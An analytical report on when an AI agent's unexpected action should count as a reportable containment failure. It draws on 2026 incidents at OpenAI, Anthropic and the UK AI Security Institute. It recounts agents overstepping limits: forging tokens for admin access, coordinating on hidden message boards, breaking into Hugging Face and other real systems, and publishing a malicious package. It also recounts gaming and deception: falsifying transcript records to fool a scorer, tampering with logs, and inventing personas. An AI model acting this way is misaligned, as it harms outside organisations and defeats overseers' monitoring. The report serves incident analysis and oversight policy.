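# When an AI agent's unexpected action counts as a containment failure

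## What a reporting line has to decide

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run code, browse the web and call other services, over many steps and with little supervision. Agents sometimes take actions that nobody asked for, and the people who run them must then decide whether to fix the fault quietly or tell someone outside the organisation. Two events at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, are at opposite ends of the range of such actions. On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run had no internet access and couldn't open the files it needed for its task, so it tried to make an internal server fetch them. The attempt failed but left an unauthorised file on the server. Two months later, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands inside the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

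A reporting line is the threshold above which an organisation must tell someone outside it about an event. Most people would want a regulator to hear about the break-in but not the stray file. Between those two events, agents took smaller steps. They left notes for one another on the internal server, found a way through it to the internet, and gave themselves administrator rights. It is hard to say at which of these steps the reporting line falls.

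### Terms

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit which systems an agent can reach. OpenAI has run sandboxes that blocked internet access but let agents install software packages from an internal server.

The boundary is a broader idea, the limit that the operator meant to set on what the agent may reach or do. It may exist only as a sentence in the prompt. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asks outside testers to word such sentences as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim turns out to be false and the agent finds a live connection, it has no instruction about what to do with it.

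A containment failure occurs when an agent reaches or affects something that its operator meant to keep out of its reach, such as when an agent confined to a test network logs in to a real company's website. The cause can be an escape or a misconfiguration. In an escape, the agent defeats a working technical barrier, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox software. In a misconfiguration, someone left the barrier out or set it wrongly, so the agent had nothing to defeat. For example, an engineer forgets to close a network route and the agent uses it. Anthropic relies on this distinction when it writes that Claude models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything" in three tests where they got into real computer systems through a connection left open by mistake.

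Papers differ in their vocabulary and in whether they count an accidentally open connection as a containment failure. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) distinguishes escapes by exploit from exposure by misconfiguration. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) uses "scope escape" for any effect outside the sanctioned scope, whether or not access was left open. Two authors' counts of "escapes" may therefore measure different things.

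A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through chance or timely intervention. In July 2026 an agent at OpenAI replaced a trusted container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) in a shared store with its own version. Any test machine that fetched the image would have run the agent's code, but OpenAI found no evidence that one did. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, separate near misses from "issues", which are standing conditions. Under their scheme, the weakness in the store was an issue, and the image swap was an incident because it was an event.

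An agent bug is an unexpected action that a team handles as an ordinary fault. For example, an agent deletes the wrong temporary folder, someone logs the mistake, restores the folder and tightens the instructions, and nobody outside the team hears of it. An event can easily be both an agent bug and a containment failure, because the first term describes how people dealt with the event and the second describes what the agent reached.

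The two also overlap because agents often escape through a bug in the everyday sense, a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights on the package server because the server accepted a forged access token and returned a valid one. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server's maker, as is normal for a bug. A patch can fix the flaw, but it doesn't address the fact that the agents had looked for a way past their limits and used the one they found.

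### Six tests

A definition of a reportable event can use any of six tests, alone or in combination. Probably the easiest to apply is whether the agent crossed a boundary, since network logs can often settle that without any inquiry into damage or motive. It still leaves a choice about failed attempts. Bouke, who audited 22 publicly documented incidents, includes events in which an agent merely attempted something outside its scope, but records a blocked attempt separately from one that succeeded. In Bouke's model the chance of an out-of-scope effect at any given attempt is a product,

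e = a × b,

where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Take an agent that oversteps at half of its attempts, behind a barrier that stops 98 per cent of them, and another that oversteps at 2 per cent of its attempts, behind a barrier that stops half. Both get through 1 per cent of the time. A line that counts only successes treats them alike, although the first case points to a troubling agent and the second to a poor barrier. In 20 of the 22 incidents the environment let the effect through, so blocked attempts hardly figure in the public record.

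An agent can be able to reach a system without being authorised to use it. In a test in May 2026, Google's Gemini model found login details for two real organisations in public repositories and used them. As Raftari points out, the fact that anyone could read those details did not give anyone permission to log in. Asking whether an action was authorised also covers cases where there was no technical barrier to cross. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave one Claude model internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions there.

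OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, divides cases along similar lines in a list of agent risks. In the version that *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses, "tool misuse" means unsafe use of a legitimate tool within the agent's granted privileges, while "rogue agents" act harmfully or deceptively outside their intended function or authorised scope. Applying this distinction in practice requires a written scope, but none of the prompts in the four incidents that Anthropic later assessed stated which systems the agent was allowed to attack.

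The third test is whether the event affected anyone outside the organisation, which helps to decide who has a claim to hear about it. The fourth is how bad the harm was, and it can support the opposite conclusion. In that May test, Gemini entered the systems of three organisations. Google said that they had been notified, but according to press reports that Raftari cites, it did not disclose the event publicly at first because it judged that they had suffered no damage.

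People ultimately care about harm, and some of it can be counted, such as deaths, financial losses or hours of outage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an incident by harm alone, as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. The best argument against relying on harm comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), who tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. A developer may see a dangerous event, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but never see the harm, which happens later on somebody else's systems. Most reporting triggers in European and Californian law require confirmed harm, so they may never be met in such a case.

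The fifth test is the agent's conduct. A harmless event can be alarming if the agent persisted after a refusal, concealed what it did, or knowingly disregarded a limit. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Twenty-five of the cases involve both. Conduct also affected judgements of the July events at OpenAI, where Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had tried to tamper with logs.

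The weak point is the word "knowingly". In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. It then re-ran the models from points in the transcripts with the evidence altered, and concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. If the reporting line had depended on what a model knew, the same events could have fallen on one side of it in July and on the other after the second study.

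The remaining test is how bad the event could have been. In one case, Gomez and colleagues rated an exposed database on a platform for agents at 2 to 3 on a five-point scale for actual harm and 4 to 5 for potential harm. Potential harm is the most speculative of the six tests because the answer depends on how many facts the assessor is willing to imagine being different. The swapped image at OpenAI would look minor if a single test machine had fetched it, and much worse if many had.

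Gomez and colleagues combine several tests in sequence. A few kinds of event, including theft of model weights and loss of developer control, go straight to the highest level whether or not harm has followed. Other events are checked for severity and spread across borders, and there is a separate check for near misses.

Suppose a shipping company asks an agent to find out why a nightly invoice report keeps failing, and tells it to stay on the reporting server. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old script, uses it to open the payroll database, reads the column names, logs out, and describes all this in its summary. This is reportable under a boundary-based definition, which counts an event once a boundary is crossed, but not under a harm-based definition, which counts an event only if a stated injury, loss or disruption followed. The other tests also give different results.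 The action was unauthorised and the password could have let the agent change everyone's pay, but nobody outside the company was affected and the agent hid nothing.

The boundary-based definition is not stricter in every case. If the agent had stayed on the reporting server and sent four thousand customers a wrong invoice using tools the company had given it for sending invoices, the event could have counted as a containment failure only under the harm-based definition.

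### Logging, escalating and reporting

Arguments about whether an agent's action "should be reported" often confuse three thresholds. The lowest is for recording the action in a log. A higher one is for escalating it within the company to someone with the power to stop the work. The reporting line itself is for disclosing it outside the company, to an affected company, a regulator or the public.

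A company may log far more agent activity than it discloses. When Anthropic went back over its records in 2026, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts of agent activity. A first pass for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, about one in fifty, for review by a Claude model. The search ended with four incidents, all of which Anthropic had already found, and no others of similar or worse severity. This was a search after the fact, not a live alarm system, so it gives only a rough idea of how much a company may log for every event it discloses.

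Companies can set the internal threshold low, because a false alarm takes up some staff time and does little other harm. The triggers that OpenAI is drawing up include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, whether or not they cause harm. OpenAI expects staff who receive one of its most serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* allows less than an hour to respond when an agent has caused harm, and less than four hours when it has bypassed a policy and harm might follow. The British environment department, Defra, goes further by telling its staff in *Report an AI incident* to report first and investigate afterwards, because it considers a missed report far more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

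None of this automatically applies to the outside line, where a report can bring legal exposure and bad publicity. But the outside line does depend on the inside one. However well the law defines a reportable event, a company won't report it to a regulator if nobody inside has noticed it or if somebody has dismissed it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

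### Two ways to get it wrong

A reporting line can miss serious events or send the recipient too many trivial ones. If it misses a serious event, an affected company may not learn that it needs to change its credentials, and other developers may be left with the same weakness in their own systems. Harm can also build up over several smaller incidents. Gomez and colleagues warn that rules that assess each incident alone overlook this accumulated harm, and they propose judging incidents with a shared cause as a group. For example, a month of stray files, notes and forged requests on one server is more significant than a single stray file.

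Requiring reports of near misses risks flooding the regulator. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If a similar ratio held for AI agents, a regulator that received ten reports of harm a year would have to prepare for up to 3,000 reports of near misses, and it might overlook an important one.

With a given test, moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Clearer wording can reduce misses without lowering the threshold, because vague wording lets companies decide that an event does not qualify. Wei and Heim describe how American road-safety rules left it unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that there were defects or that the defects were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified.

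## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI staff had at least three chances to recognise what their agents were doing before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. One team noticed part of it in late May, on-call staff looked into it on 27 June, and security staff investigated again on 5 July. Each time, their response depended on what kind of event they thought it was. Almost all the evidence about those decisions comes from OpenAI, mainly from the technical report it published on 26 August.

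The agents shared one piece of infrastructure, the internal package server. It ran Artifactory, a program by JFrog, and could reach the internet to fetch packages. OpenAI gave agents in different sandboxes the same login, and the server did not separate their activity.

### May: notes in a training run

The failed request of 8 May came from a task involving a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, and the agent reasoned about it at length before turning to Artifactory. OpenAI does not mention anyone noticing at the time, so the event went unclassified. The file the agent left behind was not the first of its kind. OpenAI's timeline records that an agent wrote an arbitrary file to the server on 20 April, but does not explain why.

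On 12 May an agent in another run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own, and over time the notes became a message board. OpenAI again mentions no reaction from staff. The agents posted with the login OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw, so a security team that looked only for break-ins would have found nothing wrong.

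Also on 13 May, an agent that needed the same protein file searched for it on Hugging Face. This agent had permission to use the internet, but it searched with a Hugging Face user's access token that had leaked online. This is the earliest use of an outsider's credentials that OpenAI describes, and it happened two months before the intrusion.

By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet from sandboxes that were supposed to have no access, partly using tips from the message board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research project went online through a controlled gateway and found six more leaked Hugging Face tokens. They used the tokens to write to a user's account and set up a relay on Hugging Face for sending web requests. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this second group to the July intrusion.

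This time, around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team did notice an agent using the message board and some instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team called this, whom it told or whether it acted. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the runs stopped.

Missing an event like this during training can do more harm than missing a bug in ordinary software, because training reinforces whatever earns a good score, while a bug stays the same until someone fixes it. OpenAI later found that in one run, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of its machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. This kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs for the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face.

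### 27 June to 7 July: an alert and an outage

By late June, some of the agents on the server were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. On 26 June, some of these agents used the forged token to gain administrator rights on Artifactory and created their own administrator accounts.

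The next day a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a scan for network services that accept connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

This decision is the hardest in the case to understand, because the responders had identified the behaviour correctly. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. A likely reason is that the agents' job was to hack, so a network scan from an ExploitGym run looked like a normal part of the test. But the test asks agents to attack an assigned target, and the server that supplies their software is not an assigned target. In effect, the staff treated the event as a minor agent bug. They apparently did not find the new administrator accounts, and the agents kept their access for another week.

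Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised account, unauthorised file stores, and plug-ins that let agents run commands on the server. They opened a security incident and concluded that someone or something had gained administrator control of the server. Later that day they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had a rebuilt server running, had blocked the route the agents had used and had told JFrog about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covered the company's presentation at the Black Hat security conference.

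The response dealt with the compromised server quickly and fairly thoroughly, but it did little about the agents. Rebuilding the server erased the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed or see why communication between agents mattered. The team had already seen the board in late May, and the responders had seen it on 27 June.

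The agents already had administrator access to the server when the on-call staff looked at them on 27 June, but nobody examined the server closely enough to discover this until there was an outage. OpenAI had no formal rule that it would wait for harm before responding seriously, but in practice it did.

### 8 to 21 July: the intrusion and its discovery

Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after it came online. Later that day they set up a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The model had trained during the weeks when the old board and the old route to the internet were available, and it still tended to look for such routes after the patches closed the ones the agents had found.

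On 9 July agents entered an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. The next day an agent found 14 leaked Hugging Face tokens and posted them on the board. On 11 July agents extracted production credentials from a Hugging Face server. About eleven and a half hours later they ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours after that they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with some internal data. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used leaked credentials for four accounts on four other services.

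OpenAI reports no internal alert between 8 and 13 July, although it already had software that scanned its models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the intrusion began. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

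Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe, and at that stage thought it was dealing with someone else's security breach.

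The agents had turned back to attacking OpenAI's own systems on 13 July, and this attack led to their discovery. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in OpenAI's cloud. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. They thought the activity was unexpected model behaviour and did not link it to the Hugging Face intrusion.

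They found the link on 20 July, in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. OpenAI made its role public the next day and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident".

### What the outside investigators found

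OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour: Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who both work at METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August and spoke with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the July message board, most of which were fragments of files.

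The investigation provides little evidence about how OpenAI classified the earlier events, because OpenAI limited its scope to 26 June to 13 July and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators saw one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. The May events, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response were out of scope, so the account of who noticed what in May and June relies on OpenAI's own statements.

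The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had itself played a small part in the intrusion. They warn that it sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. Jackson and Ford (2026) called the investigation's limits "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

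The transcripts available to the investigators on their second visit covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied a set that covered a little over 90 per cent.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart from one another.

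Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and by OpenAI's count, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents worked out within hours how to calculate the flags without attacking their targets. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first evening.

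#### Did the agents know?

The instructions for each task said to use only the specified flaw. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that their actions were outside the task. They found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

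A few agents held back. One declined to join because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

OpenAI's agents had a written limit and mentioned it while crossing it. This is better evidence that they knowingly disregarded a limit than Anthropic had about what its models believed. But a model's written reasoning may not reliably show why it acts, and the sample was small.

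#### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained records that an agent had deliberately falsified. In the most advanced cases the agent appeared to run one command while the machine ran another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests of the technique. The agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they intended to deceive people. In the clearest case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

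OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true, because a transcript can faithfully record the output an agent received even if that output misrepresents what the machine did. But the finding complicates a boundary-based definition, which relies on logs. An investigator may need a second set of logs that the agent cannot reach.

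### Neither quite safety nor quite security

OpenAI concluded that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The events of May to July support this conclusion. The message board involved no break-in at first, so there was little for a security team to find. The server takeover did look like a security incident, and the staff who handled it as one repaired the server. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, from September, OpenAI says it first understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue" and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies, meaning strategies at odds with what their developers wanted.

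Not everyone accepts the new description. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that such words draw attention away from the test environment and managers' decisions, and could give OpenAI a defence in the official inquiries into the incident. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, also rejects "rogue", because the agent did what it was asked to do, though it cheated along the way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits because the agent's behaviour was so far from what OpenAI intended, even without a malicious goal.

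Nguyen and colleagues have a point about the human decisions. People set impossible tasks, handed out a shared login, let the run continue on 27 June and restarted the tests on 7 July. But a useful incident category must also cover the agents' learned behaviour. Leaving that out would repeat the mistake of 5 July, when the response dealt with little besides the server.

OpenAI's remedy is a protocol for misaligned behaviour within its existing plan for AI safety incidents. It has three main parts:

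- **Triggers by severity.** Staff must escalate certain kinds of behaviour, at a level that depends on how serious it is. Besides attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination, the list includes getting past another company's security controls.
- **A time limit.** The 30-minute rule for pausing covers the most severe alerts. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.
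- **Decision rights.** The protocol will set out who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, arrange for affected parties to hear about it, and approve a restart.

The time limit would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. The on-call staff had confirmed that the alert was true but decided that the run did not need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep it running.

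A pause might also have helped on 19 July. Half an hour after the alert, the agents were still more than two hours away from reading the 956 secrets. But the responders first had to work out which run was responsible, and in August OpenAI was still building the tools to find and halt tests by type.

The decision rights address a different weakness. In OpenAI's account, on-call staff "advised" that the run could continue, and tests "resumed" on 7 July, but the account doesn't indicate who had the authority to make either decision. A named person who had to approve the restart might have asked why the agents had attacked the server, and might then have learned about the message board if staff had passed on what they had seen. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally.

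Had the protocol been in place in May, the attempt on 8 May would have matched one of its triggers, and the message board would have matched another. It is unclear whether either would have led to an urgent page or a line in a weekly summary, because that depends on severity levels that OpenAI was still developing in August.

### The six tests, date by date

In hindsight, even a stray file can look like a warning. To help allow for this, the table gives the earliest date when the agents did something that met each test and the earliest date when anyone at OpenAI knew enough to apply it. Escalation here means telling someone inside the company who could stop the work.

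| Test | When the agents met it | When staff could have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary crossed | 8 May if attempts count, otherwise 13 May | Late May |
| Action unauthorised | 8 May | Late May |
| Outsiders affected | 13 May | 20 July |
| Actual harm | 4 July inside OpenAI, 11 July outside | 5 July inside, 20 July outside |
| Agent's conduct | 26 June | 5 July |
| Potential harm | 26 May | 27 June |

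Some of these dates are debatable. The agent on 8 May kept trying after it was blocked, which could count as bad conduct, but the forged token on 26 June is a much clearer case. The authorisation test could apply as early as the unexplained file of 20 April. As for potential harm, staff might have worried in late May about what agents could do with internet access. By 27 June they knew that agents in a hacking test, with the usual filters off, had found a way into the internal network, and the harm that could follow was easy to foresee.

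The events of 8 and 12 May stand out now because of what happened in July, but it would be unfair to blame anyone for not escalating them at the time. OpenAI later searched millions of training and test runs for misaligned behaviour, and it says cheating in training is usually something as simple as finding an answer on a public website. One failed request, or one note asking for a file, warranted a log entry and perhaps a repair to the impossible task.

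In late May, by contrast, the team that noticed the message board also saw agents on the internet without permission. OpenAI had meant to keep agents off the internet and apart from one another, and both limits had failed at about the same time. That was reason enough to alert someone with authority over the runs, even without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI is inconsistent about how much it concedes. In its technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary published the same day, it writes "should have".

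The tests lead to different conclusions about the situation on 27 June. The agents had crossed a boundary without authorisation and could have done serious damage, but as far as the responders knew, the agents had not yet done any. Anyone who considered only actual harm would have agreed that the run could continue.

The tests based on effects outside OpenAI would have come too late to help Hugging Face. Agents had been using Hugging Face customers' tokens since 13 May, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. A company can't apply such a test until it knows where its agents have been, but it can much more easily monitor its own boundaries.

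Even so, an earlier escalation might not have prevented the intrusion. By 5 July, staff could see that the agents had met every test except the one about outsiders, and they escalated. The agents were back on the internet within three days. An escalation in late May could also have led only to a patched server and a restarted run, unless it had reached someone who saw the agents' behaviour as the problem to fix.

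## Anthropic's incidents: outside systems reached without an escape

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw in a package server before they could reach the internet, and almost anyone would call that an escape. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems, tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and gave the police a false tip about a killing. The Claude models hardly ever had to defeat a barrier first, so a definition of containment failure that requires an escape would miss nearly all of these events.

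### Attacks through a connection left open

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. By the next day it had found three incidents, in which its models had entered the systems of three organisations. It started notifying them on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had contacted by then had not noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January.

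All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests on practice networks, where the goal, as in ExploitGym, was to retrieve a hidden string. Irregular, a testing company, built the environments. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in released versions.

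The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the model gave its target machine a network address that clashed with another machine's, which cut the target off and made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but a second configuration error stopped the command for doing so from working. It tried to give up seven more times. It also looked for other machines, gained administrator access to one that belonged to an outside organisation, and read one person's personal information there.

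Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that had nearly the same name as a real one. In four runs it failed to reach its goal inside the test and attacked the real company's website. It downloaded users' records, and in the most aggressive run it deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 read in a test document that someone at the fictional company would install a Python package that did not yet exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Publishing it took a long time because the model needed an email address to open an account, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One of them belonged to a security company and leaked login details, which the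 model used to enter that company's live database.

An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other machines, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

### A connection left open on purpose

On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs in which seven models tackled simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

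In the worst incident, an agent proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

AISI states that no model escaped its sandbox. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so the connection was not a misconfiguration either. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction. The agents' actions were wrong because they crossed a limit that the people running the test had assumed but not stated.

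AISI therefore had to decide afterwards which actions were out of bounds. That is easy for invented identities, but it would be harder if an agent had opened an account on a website to download a tool. The count also depends on the unit. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, mostly from one agent, so the same events can be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions.

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

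### Forms on public websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October into four categories. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in their own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies.

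One of those agencies was the State Department, which received 20 visa applications from Claude agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one was filed in May and 19 in August, and that the department had not processed any when Anthropic discovered them. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load.

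Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia that had a form for witnesses. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

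The notification went to spam, and the police did not investigate. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and the White House now requires companies to disclose such actions (Stan, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, 2026).

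Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact. That description is fair, but the impact was minimal partly because a spam filter blocked the tip. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted police time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person, and nobody involved in the test had done anything to prevent that.

### What counts as an escape, and what the searches found

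On 31 August Anthropic distinguished sandbox escapes, which require a model to exploit a flaw in the sandbox, from sandbox misconfigurations. It had already used automated monitors to search transcripts of its recent internal tests for both. It found no escapes from its own sandboxes. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to the compromise of an outside system.

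Both findings are reassuring, but neither covers the four break-ins, which took place in Irregular's environments. If someone had asked Anthropic only about escapes, it could have answered that there were none, even though its models had entered the systems of at least four outside organisations that year.

Defining an escape as getting past a working technical barrier can also lead to counting the wrong events. The closest match in Anthropic's disclosures is probably the models' use of URL shorteners to get around working limits in the fetching tool. A count of escapes might then include a shortened web link but leave out the malicious package on PyPI.

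Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from three to four when it examined more transcripts, although the definition had not changed. Its July search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it used AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, and found the January incident in the missed transcripts.

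Anthropic then ran the wider search mentioned earlier. It covered 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of agents working for other agents. The first stage kept only the 9.2 million transcripts with traces such as public network addresses. In the second stage, a Claude model read those.

A search like this can find attacks that the victims never noticed, but not attacks that left no recognisable address in the text or that appear only in records outside the set. It can also miss damage that wasn't reported back to the model, since a transcript contains only what the model did and what came back.

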